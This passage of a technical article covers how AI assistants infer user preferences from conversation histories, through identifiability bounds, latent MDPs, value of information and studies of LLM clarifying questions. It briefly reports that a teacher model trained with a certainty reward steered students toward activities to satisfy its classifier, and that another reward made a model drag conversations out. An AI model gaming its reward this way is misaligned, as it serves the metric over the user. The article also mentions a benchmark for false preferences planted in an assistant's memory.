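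Berk also showed that the belief may never settle. These two hypotheses fit equally badly when a user asks for something shorter about 61.3% of the time. At the exact rate where they tie, the belief keeps swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

A high posterior probability therefore doesn't show that the model is right. A developer can check the model by comparing the user's messages with what the leading hypothesis predicts. If the user belonged to the 80% type, 65 requests in 100 would be almost four standard deviations below the expected 80.

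The assistant's own replies can make the problem worse. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study learners whose actions affect what they see next and sometimes never converge. An assistant might become confident that a user wants verdicts and start writing short replies, which would give the user less reason to ask for something shorter. If its model ignored this effect, the assistant would treat the lack of requests as evidence for the opposite type, go back to long replies, and start the cycle again.

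### More hypotheses, more computation

The obvious remedy is to give the assistant more hypotheses. If its model had included a type of user who asks for something shorter 65% of the time, with the same prior as the other types, the 100 messages would have favoured that type over the type that wants verdicts by about 440 to 1. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) applies this idea by having the assistant maintain a belief over the user's biases as well as their reward function. Such an assistant could consider that a user may pick short replies out of habit. The extra hypotheses don't always help, because a habit and a preference sometimes predict exactly the same choices.

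They also take a lot of computation. Thirty yes-or-no features make more than a billion user types, and an exact update has to revise the probability of each one. Planning is even harder. Fern and colleagues prove that their hidden-goal problem is PSPACE-complete, as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if every action has a predictable effect. The proof relies on an unusual kind of user whose actions reveal almost nothing until it is too late. If users are competent on their own, accept useful help and lose nothing from useless help, a simple policy that doesn't plan ahead performs almost as well as one that knows the goal. A variant that doesn't need to know which goals are common has regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals.

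In practice, researchers have mostly kept the problem small. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), the few earlier experiments with assistance games used around ten or fewer discrete reward parameters. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. They also argue that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best achievable reward is computationally hard.

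For large problems, assistants have to approximate. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller report that an approximate belief can often stay fairly close to the exact one. One approximation is to keep a separate probability for each feature, which takes thirty numbers instead of a billion, but the assistant then no longer represents how the features are related. Suppose a user keeps asking for something shorter, either because they want a verdict or because they are in a hurry. If they then mention that they are about to board a train, an exact update would lower the probability that they want a verdict. With separate probabilities, the assistant would become more confident that the user is in a hurry but would not change its estimate that they want a verdict.

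## When a history identifies the user, and how long that takes

A history helps an assistant only to the extent that different types of user produce different histories, however carefully the assistant updates its beliefs. Suppose the assistant follows a fixed policy. Two types of user are *observationally equivalent* under that policy if they would produce the same probability distribution over histories. A feature is *identifiable* under the policy if no two types that differ in that feature are observationally equivalent. Because the definition compares distributions, a feature can be identifiable even when any single history could have come from either of two types that differ in it. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) separates identification from the problem of limited data. Econometricians first suppose that they know the distribution exactly and ask what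 it determines, and only then ask how well a finite sample can estimate it.

### Four meanings of "identifiable"

Suppose an assistant always gives a verdict, and every user replies "thanks". Its histories can't show which users would have preferred a list of considerations, so this feature is not identifiable *under the policy in use*. It is identifiable *under some policy*, because if the assistant sometimes gave a list instead, users who want verdicts would more often reply "so which one?" An assistant can also start with a policy that reveals the feature but abandon it too early, once it is confident of the answer. Some features are not identifiable under any policy, because users who differ in them would behave identically in any conversation.

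A user who is identifiable in the limit may not be identifiable within a usable time. If users who want verdicts ask for something shorter 52% of the time and other users do so 48% of the time, an endless history would be enough to tell the two groups apart, but a month of ordinary use would not.

In the least demanding sense, a feature is identifiable if the history pins it down *as far as the decision requires*. One user may want a verdict because they are in a hurry, and another because they trust the assistant. If the same reply is best for both, D is zero for that pair and confusing them does no harm. Often the data only narrow a feature to a range, in which case it is *partially identified*. Suppose a history shows that a user's weight on salary, as against living near an ailing parent, is between 0.6 and 0.9. If the new job is the better choice at any weight above 0.5, the assistant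 needs no more precision. Molinari makes the same point about economic data, where a range wider than necessary can still settle whether an intervention has a non-negative effect.

In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) study an analyst who sees how often a population chooses each option and wants to know how common each type of person is. The analyst knows which options each type might choose, but not how likely each choice is. Identification is *global* if it holds whatever those probabilities are, and *generic* if it fails only in exceptional cases, such as when two types happen to choose with exactly the same frequencies. Kops and colleagues prove that the mix of types is generically identifiable exactly when we can pair each type with a different option that it might choose. If no such pairing exists, the mix is never identifiable. For example, a provider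 that records only thumbs up and thumbs down can't recover the proportions of three types from the overall frequencies, because there are only two reactions to pair with the three types.

### A lower bound for policies that see the history

We can extend the single-shot bound to a policy that sees the history. Call the two types' distributions P₁ and P₂, and count the current prompt as part of the history h. The *total variation distance* between them is

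TV = ½ × [sum over h of |P₁(h) − P₂(h)|]

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if the two types never produce the same history. The overlap between the distributions is the sum, over all histories h, of the smaller of P₁(h) and P₂(h), and it equals 1 − TV.

If the policy answers history h with the reply a(h), the two types' expected regrets add up to

sum over h of [P₁(h) × R(a(h), z₁) + P₂(h) × R(a(h), z₂)]

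Now replace both probabilities with the smaller of the two. Regret is never negative, so this can only lower the total. For each history, the two regrets then have the same weight, and by the definition of D they add up to at least D. The whole sum is therefore at least D × (1 − TV), and at least one type bears half of it or more:

worst-case regret ≥ (D/2) × (1 − TV)

Choosing replies at random doesn't help, for the same reason as before. If TV is zero, the bound is D/2 and the single-shot argument still applies, however long the history is. A thousand exchanges about spelling and boiling points make the job-offer problem no easier if both types of user would have had them equally often.

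The table applies the bound to the job offer, with the mixed reply available and D = 0.8. It assumes that earlier messages are independent given the user's type, and that the types differ only in how often they ask for something shorter.

| Earlier messages | TV, 80% against 40% | Lowest possible worst-case regret | TV, 52% against 48% | Lowest possible worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
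| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 100 | over 0.999 | under 0.0001 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Like the original D/2, these lower bounds may not be achievable. After one message at 80% against 40%, the bound on the sum of the two regrets is 0.48, but the lowest sum any policy can achieve is the 0.6 calculated earlier. If the assistant could choose only between the verdict and the considerations, D would be 1 and the bound would be exactly 0.6.

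The distance also depends on the assistant's earlier replies, since they affect what the user writes next. Two policies that talk to the same person for the same length of time can have very different values of TV.

### What happens in the limit

If a user's messages are independent draws from a distribution that depends on their type, the overlap between two identifiable types shrinks to zero as the history grows. The corresponding result for beliefs is *posterior consistency*, which means that the belief concentrates on the true type. The first general theorem of this kind is by the mathematician Joseph Doob, from 1949. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, gives a full proof under these conditions:

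- given the user's type, the observations are independent and all follow the same distribution
- different types produce different distributions
- the probability of each event varies with the type in a measurable way, a technical condition that ordinary models meet
- the true type is a random draw from the prior

With probability 1, the belief then concentrates in ever smaller neighbourhoods of the true type. The proof uses the fact that, in an endless record, the frequency of each kind of message converges to its true probability. Those probabilities determine the distribution, which in turn determines the type.

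Doob's guarantee covers a set of types whose total prior probability is 1. If the assistant works with a finite list of types and gives each a positive prior probability, that set includes the whole list. With a continuous range of types, consistency may fail at some of them, and the theorem doesn't show which. Miller mentions the extreme case of a prior that puts all its probability on one type, which satisfies the theorem but is wrong about users of every other type.

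In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz proved a stronger result, which guarantees consistency at each true type that meets two conditions. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) explains that the prior must give positive probability to every Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood of that type, and that there must be tests that separate the type from all types outside a neighbourhood of it, with error rates that go to zero uniformly. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) remarks that Doob's theorem may be all a Bayesian requires, while a frequentist demands more. A provider that trusts its prior and cares about its users as a group could accept Doob's guarantee, but a user with an unusual combination of wants has more reason to ask for Schwartz's.

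Real conversations don't meet these conditions exactly. Each message depends on the assistant's last reply, and what a user wants can change between sessions. The theorems also give no limit on how long identification takes. They apply equally whether two types differ by 80% against 40% or by 52% against 48%.

### How fast the evidence grows

The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives the speed. Each message adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the logarithm of the odds. If the user is of type 1, the average amount added is

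K = sum over o of P₁(o) × ln[P₁(o) / P₂(o)]

where o runs over the possible messages. Starting from even odds, it takes about ln 99 / K exchanges to reach odds of 99 to 1, and ln 99 is about 4.6. For 80% against 40%, K = 0.8 × ln 2 − 0.2 × ln 3, or 0.335.

| How often each type asks for something shorter | K per informative exchange | Exchanges to reach 99 to 1 | If one exchange in ten is informative |
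|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 0.335 | about 14 | about 140 |
| 52% and 48% | 0.0032 | about 1,400 | about 14,000 |

At one informative exchange a day, the 1,400 would take almost four years.

These are averages, and individual users vary a good deal. With percentages of 80% and 40%, the odds after exactly 14 messages will be 99 to 1 or better for only 45% of the users who want verdicts. That rises to 91% after 28 messages. If the two percentages are right, the chance that the odds ever reach 99 to 1 in favour of the wrong type is at most 1 in 99.

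A less favourable prior adds relatively little time, because the required evidence grows with the logarithm of the prior odds. If only one user in four wants a verdict, the 14 exchanges become 17. If only one in a million does, they become 55. Weak evidence adds much more time. When the two rates are close, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of exchanges.

The last column of the table assumes that the assistant knows which exchanges are informative. Suppose it doesn't, and that in the other nine exchanges out of ten, users of both types ask for something shorter half the time. Pooling all the exchanges gives overall rates of 53% and 49%, and reaching 99 to 1 then takes about 1,400 exchanges instead of 140. The rarity of informative exchanges already slows the inference, and being unable to tell them from routine ones makes it take about ten times as long again.

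### Learning how each type behaves

In these calculations, the assistant already knows the 80% and the 40%, but a provider has to learn such figures from users whose types it never observes. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *RL for Latent MDPs*, using a *latent Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a POMDP in which the decision-maker sees the state. A latent MDP consists of M MDPs with the same states and actions. One is chosen at random at the start of each episode and stays fixed and hidden until the episode ends. For an assistant, each MDP would describe how one type of user responds, and an episode would be the whole interaction with one user.

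Kwon and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the number of episodes a learner needs grows in proportion to (SA/M)^M / ε², where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, M the number of types, and ε the permitted loss of value. With 20 states, 10 actions and 10 types, (SA/M)^M is 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. The proof uses an example that resembles a combination lock, in which only one sequence of M actions earns a reward, and only for one type. Every other sequence earns nothing and gives no clue about the right one.

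The problem is far easier if the learner finds out the type at the end of each episode, for example from an honest questionnaire, because the number of episodes needed then grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without this information, Kwon and colleagues require the types to be *δ-strongly separated*, meaning that in every state and after every action, the distributions of what comes next differ by at least δ between any two types. They also require a fairly accurate starting model and episodes whose length grows as 1/δ⁴, multiplied by logarithmic factors. In simulations with seven types, 15 states and episodes of 30 steps, an algorithm that inferred the types from a good starting model did as well as one that learned the true type after each episode. From a poor starting model, it settled on a wrong model and a worse policy.

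Under additional assumptions, a learner can obtain the starting model from data, but this can take many episodes. Kwon and colleagues used a million short episodes for a problem with three types, seven states and two actions, and the method failed when δ was below 0.2.

*Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) reduced the required episode length from a scale of 1/δ⁴ to 1/δ², where δ is the separation between types in total variation distance. At δ = 0.1, that factor falls from 10,000 to 100. With L types, no algorithm can learn all such problems from a polynomial number of episodes if the episodes are much shorter than log(L/ε)/δ². If they are longer than this by a modest logarithmic factor, an algorithm can, and it doesn't need a good starting model.

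The threshold comes from the time needed to identify the type. When the model is known, picking the most likely type after n exchanges gives the wrong answer with probability at most

L × exp(−δ² × n / 2)

With eight types and δ = 0.4, the distance between 80% and 40%, this guarantees an error of 1% or less after 84 exchanges. At δ = 0.04, it takes about 8,400 exchanges. These figures are higher than 14 and 1,400 partly because there are more types and partly because the guarantee covers every problem with that much separation.

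Strong separation is a demanding assumption for conversations, because users of different types would have to respond differently even when asking for the boiling point of ethanol. Chen and colleagues also prove results under weaker conditions. In one version, the types need only become distinguishable over a history, whatever policy the assistant follows. In another, they must be distinguishable under an optimal policy, and the learner must already know of an exploration policy that reveals the differences. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a wider class of problems with hidden states. When observations differ enough between states, the learner has the added task of learning to recognise the states, but the problem otherwise scales much as it would if they were visible.

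The best policy can be hard to compute even when the model is known. The planning algorithm of Chen and colleagues tracks the full history for the first W exchanges, then acts as if the most likely type were certain. Its running time grows as (SA)^W. They show that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm can do much better in general.

### Rare situations and unreliable feedback

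Two users can behave alike in almost every exchange and differ only in the few that matter most, such as a decision about a job, an operation or a divorce. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper on learning from human feedback, gives a lower bound for such cases. It considers two possible worlds whose rewards differ only in a rare set of contexts, a fraction α of the total. The learner receives up to n labels, each showing which of two replies someone preferred. Outside the rare contexts, either reply is equally likely to be preferred. Within them, a given reply is preferred with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other.

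Each label from a rare context contributes a divergence of κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε), where atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. The learner can't choose which contexts arise, so it expects at most nα labels from the rare ones, and the total divergence is at most nακ. By a standard inequality, any method for telling the worlds apart is then wrong with probability at least ¼ × exp(−nακ). If γ is the average value lost by following the policy for the wrong world, the learner's worst-case loss is at least

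(γ/4) × exp(−n × α × κ)

Suppose one exchange in a hundred is of the rare kind, and the labels on those exchanges split 60 to 40. The bound is still 11% of γ after 1,000 labels and falls to 1% only after about 4,000. One user is unlikely to provide that many explicit comparisons even in years of use.

Gaikwad also considers a learner with an oracle that flags the rare contexts. A majority vote over 230 flagged labels reduces the loss to 1% of γ, but if one context in a hundred is rare, collecting those labels takes about 23,000 exchanges. An assistant could avoid waiting for real job offers if it could ask the user about hypothetical ones.

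The paper describes the labels inconsistently. Its stated rule is that they favour the *truly better* reply with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. But the better reply also changes from one world to the other, so the two reversals cancel and the labels have the same distribution in both. No number of labels would then separate the worlds, with or without an oracle. The proof instead uses the rule described above, in which the probabilities refer to a fixed reply. Real users could be indistinguishable in a similar way if one thanks the assistant for blunt advice because it helps, and another thanks it for the same advice out of politeness.

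The bound applies to an average over all contexts, which makes it less alarming. Rewards in the model lie between 0 and 1, so if rare contexts make up 1% of the total, γ is at most 0.01 and the bound is at most 0.0025. A provider that tracks average satisfaction would hardly notice a loss of that size, even though the loss can be large for an individual user, such as one who gets the wrong advice about an operation.

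### Harm done before the type is known

The number of exchanges needed to identify a user is a sensible measure when the mistakes made along the way are small and correctable. For example, fourteen replies of the wrong length do little damage. But a new user might ask in their third message whether to resign tomorrow, and a policy that works well by the fifteenth message doesn't help with that reply.

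The total variation bound applies to that reply with its own value of D. Suppose everything in the job-offer table is worth a hundred times as much, so that D = 80. After five earlier messages at 80% against 40%, the worst-case regret is at least 14. After twenty it is at least 2.1, still more than twice the difference between the best and worst replies in the ordinary case. The learning guarantees for latent MDPs give little protection here because they allow losses in early episodes for the sake of better results in later ones, and a user who resigned in an early episode doesn't get a later one.

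One response is to hold back until the belief is strong enough. Gaikwad describes a learner that can abstain and pass the question to a human, at a cost c, whenever its belief is too close to even. In a simple version of this rule, giving the wrong advice costs ℓ and giving the right advice costs nothing. The assistant should then commit itself only when

P(wrong type) × ℓ < c

With c = 0.1 and ℓ = 1, the odds must exceed 9 to 1, which takes about 7 exchanges at 80% against 40%. With ℓ = 100, they must exceed 999 to 1, which takes about 21. A mistake that is a hundred times as harmful requires only three times as many exchanges because the odds grow exponentially with the number of exchanges. At 52% against 48%, reaching the same two thresholds takes about 690 and 2,200 exchanges.

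This rule is only as reliable as its likelihoods. If the assistant's model omits the user's true type, the odds can still pass 999 to 1 in favour of a wrong one. Holding back can also do irreversible harm, since the user loses the job if the offer expires while the assistant is still listing considerations.

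## Watching the user and asking the user

An assistant that is too unsure to commit to a guess about the user can ask. So far the evidence about the user has come mostly from *passive inference*, in which the assistant gives the replies that seem best for reasons other than learning about the user, then learns from what the user does next. *Elicitation* means asking or acting to learn about the user, even though this makes the exchange somewhat worse. The obvious form of elicitation is a clarifying question. An assistant also elicits when it shows a verdict beside a list of considerations to see which the user picks, or swaps their order to check whether the user always picks the first.

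### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is the expected utility of the best reply after the answer, minus the expected utility of the best reply now:

VOI = [sum over y of P(y) × max over a of E(u(a, z) | y)] − max over a of E(u(a, z))

Here y ranges over the possible answers, and E is the expectation under the assistant's belief, updated on y where y appears. The value is never negative, because the assistant can ignore the answer. It is zero if no answer would change the reply.

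In the job-offer case with even odds, the mixed reply has a value of 0.6. A truthful answer from the user raises the value of the next reply to 1, a gain of 0.4. If the time and attention the question takes from the user reduce that value by 0.1, asking yields 0.9.

| Probability that the user wants a verdict | Best reply without asking | Value of a truthful answer | Net gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
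| 50% | Mixed (0.60) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 67% | Verdict (0.67) | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 80% | Verdict (0.80) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 94% | Verdict (0.94) | 0.06 | −0.04 |

For a single decision, asking the user is worthwhile only if the probability is between 10% and 90%. The same 9-to-1 threshold applies to passing a decision to a human when that is equally burdensome, and higher stakes widen the range in both cases.

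An answer is worth more if the system remembers it for later decisions. At 94% confidence, asking is worthwhile if the answer serves two decisions of the same kind. At even odds, an answer that serves five decisions is worth 2.0 if the assistant would otherwise learn nothing. It is usually worth less, because the assistant also learns by watching. Suppose it observes once between decisions whether the user asks for something shorter, with the earlier rates of 80% and 40%. The expected loss from not knowing the user's type then falls from 0.40 at the first decision to 0.18 at the fifth, and the answer is worth about 1.4 in total.

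These figures hold only if people know what they want and say so. If answers are right only 80% of the time, an answer at even odds is worth 0.2 for one decision instead of 0.4. At 70%, asking is no better than the mixed reply once the burden of the question is counted, and at 60% the answer itself adds nothing. Questions also annoy people. If a fraction r of users give up when asked and get nothing, asking yields 0.9 × (1 − r), which beats the mixed reply only while r is below a third. A provider could estimate r by asking a random share of users the question and comparing how often they and the other users leave.

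An assistant that judges each question separately can also miss useful ones. Suppose the user wants to live near an ailing parent, and the assistant doesn't know which of two cities the parent lives in or which of them the job is in. If all four combinations are equally likely, learning either fact alone leaves the chance of a match at 50%, but learning both shows whether the cities match. An assistant that considers only the next question will see no value in asking for either fact. *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (2017) gives an example of this kind, in which a learner who always picks the most useful next signal returns to one source forever and never tries two others that help only in combination. Under the paper's main assumptions, however, picking signals this way eventually agrees with the best plan.

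### How a policy can stop learning

An assistant that never asks questions and always gives the reply that looks best now follows what researchers call a *greedy* or *myopic* policy. It still learns about the user from their reactions, but it sees reactions only to the replies it gives.

Suppose the assistant can reply only with a verdict or a list of considerations. As in the example of the two flats, one user in four wants a verdict, and a list prompts "so which one?" from 60% of those users and 10% of the others. The assistant starts with the list. If the user replies "so which one?", the assistant's estimate of the probability that the user wants a verdict rises to 67%, and it switches to verdicts. Every user replies "thanks" to a verdict, so the estimate then never changes from 67%.

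A user who really wants the considerations has a 10% chance of causing this switch in the first exchange, and about a 16% chance of ever causing it. After the switch, every reply is worth nothing to that user, so the total loss grows in proportion to the number of exchanges. Yet at 67%, a truthful answer is worth 0.33 for the next reply alone, so asking one question would be well worth the 0.1 it subtracts. Real users sometimes complain, which gives the assistant a chance to correct its mistake, but a polite user may not.

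Economists call this *incomplete learning* and first studied it in pricing, where a seller finds out how customers respond only at the prices it tries. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) showed that a seller with a finite set of prices may never learn the true demand, even under an optimal policy. McLennan (1984) extended the result to a seller that can choose from a continuous range of prices and faces one of two possible demand curves.

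*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives a numerical example. At price p, the chance of a sale is 1.4 − 0.9p under one demand curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the other, and the best prices are 0.78 and 1.33 respectively. At a price of 1, both curves give a 50% chance, so a sale there is no evidence for either. A greedy seller charges exactly 1 when it gives the second curve a probability of two-thirds. As its belief approaches two-thirds, its price approaches 1, each sale provides less evidence, and the belief can't cross that value.

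From even odds, the greedy seller always ends up at this point if the second curve is true, and half the time if the first is. In simulations it lost, on average, the ideal profit from about 27 of its first 500 customers. Harrison and colleagues propose charging a different price whenever the belief comes near that point. With an experimental price of 0.5, the seller lost the profit from about four of 2,000 customers. The loss rose to the profit from 144 customers with a price of 1, where both curves agree and sales can't help the seller tell which is true.

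A compromise reply can trap an assistant in the same way. If both types of user react alike to it, a greedy assistant whose belief is between 40% and 60% will send it every time and never learn more about the user's type, at a regret of 0.4 per decision.

Loertscher and McLennan (2012), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, prove that even a decision-maker who considers the future value of experiments can fall into the trap, with any number of possible hypotheses, if later rewards count for little enough. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites Kelly's 1981 proof that the Gittins index rule, a standard rule for such problems, leads to complete learning when future rewards count in full. A developer who trains an assistant only on ratings of single replies gives future rewards no weight.

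The failures in the pricing examples are part of a broader pattern. In a *bandit* problem, a decision-maker repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of that pick. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove that a wide range of myopic behaviour, including the greedy policy, fails badly in these problems. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) finds that the greedy policy succeeds only where repeating a wrong choice is enough to reveal that it is wrong, and that any reasonable algorithm would succeed there too. When everyone responds to a verdict with "thanks", repeating a wrong verdict doesn't reveal that it is wrong.

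### How well language models ask

A language model has to think of a useful question, put it into words and then use the answer. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this. GPT-4o plays a user with hidden preferences, the assistant under test asks one question per turn, and a second copy of GPT-4o judges whether the assistant's latest output satisfies every preference. The assistants tested were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all small, older models.

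In one task, a user with one to three preferences asks for advice, and the assistant has ten turns to find those preferences. With three preferences, success ranged from 87% to 93% on medical care but from 17% to 50% on shopping. The abstract's overall range of 32% to 98% leaves out the worst results. The order of questions mattered. One user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question, while Qwen2.5-7B first asked about regions of India, particular dishes and festivals, and asked about dietary restrictions in its fifth.

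The assistants sometimes failed to ask about a preference, but more often they discovered one and then neglected it later in the conversation or applied it only in part. The formula for the value of information assumes that the assistant gives the best reply once it has the answer, so it overstates how much these models gain from asking.

The users in these tests are *passive*, meaning they answer questions truthfully but volunteer nothing. Tsaknakis and colleagues also tried *active* users in a summarising task. The assistant showed a draft with each question, and the user could comment on the draft instead of answering. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patent documents rose from 64% to 100%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's on Wikipedia articles rose from 67% to 80%. The active users had both a draft to react to and more freedom to speak, so the gains could have come from either or both. People often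 find it easier to say what is wrong with a draft than to describe what they want, so showing a draft may itself be a good way to elicit preferences.

The scores are rough. Each conversation ends at the first output that the judge accepts, so an assistant gets several attempts and a lenient judge can wrongly accept any of them. Three Claude models checked the judge's work, and by their majority vote it had followed its instructions in 74% of conversations.

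### Rewarding a model for finding out

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to ask early questions whose benefit comes several turns later. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, add a bonus at every turn. A separate model reads the conversation and estimates the probability of each user type, and the bonus is

P(true type | conversation after this turn) − P(true type | conversation before this turn)

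Over a whole conversation, these bonuses add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so a long conversation earns no more than a short one that ends with the same belief. When Wan and colleagues instead rewarded the accuracy of the estimate at every turn, the model learned to drag conversations out. They cite a theorem that bonuses based on differences affect how easily training finds the best policy, but not which policy is best. They state it for endless conversations with discounted rewards. In a conversation that ends, a policy can still earn more by finding out the user's type.

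They trained a model to teach simulated students who had one of two learning styles. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared its conversations with those of a model trained without the bonus. It judged the new model better at personalisation in 75% of pairs, but better in overall quality in only 40%. With a version based on the logarithm of the probability, the figures were 74% and 57.5%.

Rewarding certainty instead of accuracy had a worse side effect. The teacher insisted on hands-on activities even when some students said they preferred stories. Wan and colleagues suspect the teacher was steering the conversation to make the separate model confident of one type. The accuracy bonus discourages this, but it requires knowing the user's true type, which developers know for simulated students but hardly ever for real users.

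### From simulated users to real ones

Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, also use simulation to train assistants that offer help without waiting for a request. The assistant draws out the user's preferences by making suggestions, which the user accepts, rejects or ignores. GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each of 1,000 invented people, and these simulated users' reactions to suggestions provided about 100,000 training examples. After training, a small Llama model agreed with the simulated users about whether to interrupt at 74% of possible moments, up from 15%. A coin toss would agree half the time, so part of the gain only brought the model up to chance.

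Adapting to each user's feedback added 10 percentage points in unfamiliar situations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 20 points. Training on 1,000 personas was no better than training on 100, perhaps because the extra personas expressed much the same preferences. The results also depended on which model simulated the users. In a separate test, agreement on timing was 88% with GPT-4.1, 55% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama users rated the assistant's suggestions highest.

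If swapping simulators has this much effect, the scores are a weak guide to real people, who contradict themselves, change their minds and tire of questions. Xuan and colleagues therefore also ran two studies with 34 participants. In one, participants each compared ten pairs of suggestions for everyday situations and picked the personalised one 62% of the time. But these suggestions were personalised for an invented persona the participants knew nothing about. Their preference may mean that the trained assistant makes more sensible suggestions in general, so it isn't evidence that the assistant can infer what a particular person wants.

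The other study, which is closer to the question, randomly assigned the same people to an assistant that adapted to their feedback, one that never did, or one that alternated. After ten interactions, the group with the adaptive assistant gave higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction, and participants described fewer interruptions during focused work. Some people with the fixed assistant noticed that their ratings had no effect. Each group had only about eleven people, so Xuan and colleagues treat these differences as descriptive. Participants were also paid $15 for a session of about an hour in which they rated five aspects of every suggestion, and few ordinary users would give an assistant that much feedback.

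## Lasting traits and passing states

A user may truthfully ask for a verdict on Monday and for the considerations on Thursday. To use Monday's answer well, an assistant has to know how long it will stay true. A *persistent feature* keeps its value across sessions, while a *transient feature* changes from one session to the next. The simplest model of both has three levels. If each message gets a score for how short a reply the user seems to want, then

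score = trait + state + noise

Each user has a *trait* that never changes. The *state* stays the same within a session but takes a new random value in the next one, and the *noise* differs from message to message.

Suppose the user's state varies between sessions with a variance of 1, and the noise in each message's score has a variance of 4. The average score of 100 messages from one session estimates the trait with an error variance of 1 + 4/100 = 1.04. With five messages from each of 20 sessions, the error variance is 1/20 + 4/100 = 0.09. Adding messages from the same session reduces the error from noise but not the error from the state.

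A provider can measure all three levels if it knows who wrote each message and in which session. Across users, the covariance of two messages from different sessions equals the variance of the trait. If the messages are from the same session, the covariance also includes the variance of the state. The remaining variance is noise.

Even perfect knowledge of the trait doesn't reveal the user's current state. If states are independent across sessions, the distribution of earlier sessions is the same whatever state the user is in now. The total variation distance between the histories' distributions under two possible current states is then zero, so the lower bound of D/2 applies to the first reply of every session, with two states of one user in place of two types. The assistant can still learn from the history how often this user is in each state, which helps it do well on average.

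### Cases between trait and state

Many features fit neither level exactly. Someone who has always preferred short replies may still want long ones about their health. The pressure of a deadline lasts for a week of sessions and ends on a known date, but it may return every quarter. Grief can last for years, fade unevenly and return on an anniversary. A political conversion replaces one lasting trait with another, so earlier messages that were good evidence of the user's views become misleading.

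*CAPTURE* (2026) introduces a benchmark for telling real changes in preference from false ones that an attacker plants in an assistant's memory. The real changes are abrupt, gradual, recurring or context-switching. A conversion is abrupt, fading grief is gradual, quarterly deadlines are recurring, and a preference for brevity only in some situations is context-switching. How lasting a feature is also depends on how often someone uses the assistant. Grief that lasts a year is almost a trait if the person talks to the assistant every day, but a passing state if they only ask about their annual tax return.

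In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of people's behaviour reflects lasting traits. They took 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, each of whom had posted in three communities, and had GPT-4o score every post on 26 scales of personality, values, motivation and attitude to risk. Differences between people accounted for 26% to 28% of the variance in scores, and differences among the same person's posts accounted for the other 72% to 74%. They conclude that passing states outweigh lasting traits.

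The within-person share also contains measurement noise, as *Personas Are Not People* (2026) notes, and one post per community can't separate noise from state. The noise may be large, because when Harry and colleagues scored the posts by two methods, the two scores for the same scale correlated at only 0.06 on average. They reply that posts in forums about depression and suicide scored higher on neuroticism, as expected, and that the shares were almost the same on all 26 scales. The forum result does suggest a real effect of context. The uniform shares are less convincing, because Harry and colleagues acknowledge that sampling error inflates the between-person share when each person has only three posts. If their calculation doesn't correct for this, that share would be about 25% on every scale even if each person's three posts were unrelated.

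### Does a disagreement last?

As the job-offer example showed, an even split in anonymous answers may come from two groups with fixed, opposing preferences or from people choosing at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* shows which data can distinguish these cases.

In its model, each person has a fixed type, z. Their answer to a question is +1 (verdict), −1 (considerations) or 0, which covers ties, refusals and indecision. If m(z) is the average answer of type z, three quantities describe the population:

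- μ, the average of m(z) over everyone
- τ, the variance of m(z) between people, which the paper calls persistent disagreement
- α, the probability that an answer is 0

If the form allows only +1 or −1, and people whose answer would be 0 toss a fair coin, the share of anonymous answers for the verdict is (1 + μ)/2. The answers therefore determine μ, but they restrict α and τ only to α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². Every combination of α and τ within those limits produces the same data.

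Asking the same person twice reveals τ. Given the person's type, the model treats the two answers as independent, each with mean m(z), so their expected product is m(z)². Averaging over people gives μ² + τ, and subtracting μ² leaves

τ = Cov(first answer, second answer)

There is a simpler way to see this. Two answers of +1 or −1 disagree with probability (1 − expected product)/2. The expected product is μ² for two different people and μ² + τ for one person who answers twice. Therefore

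disagreement between people − disagreement within one person = τ/2

An option to abstain reveals α directly. The table applies these results to an even split.

| Explanation of the even split | Two people disagree | One person's two answers disagree | People abstain if they can |
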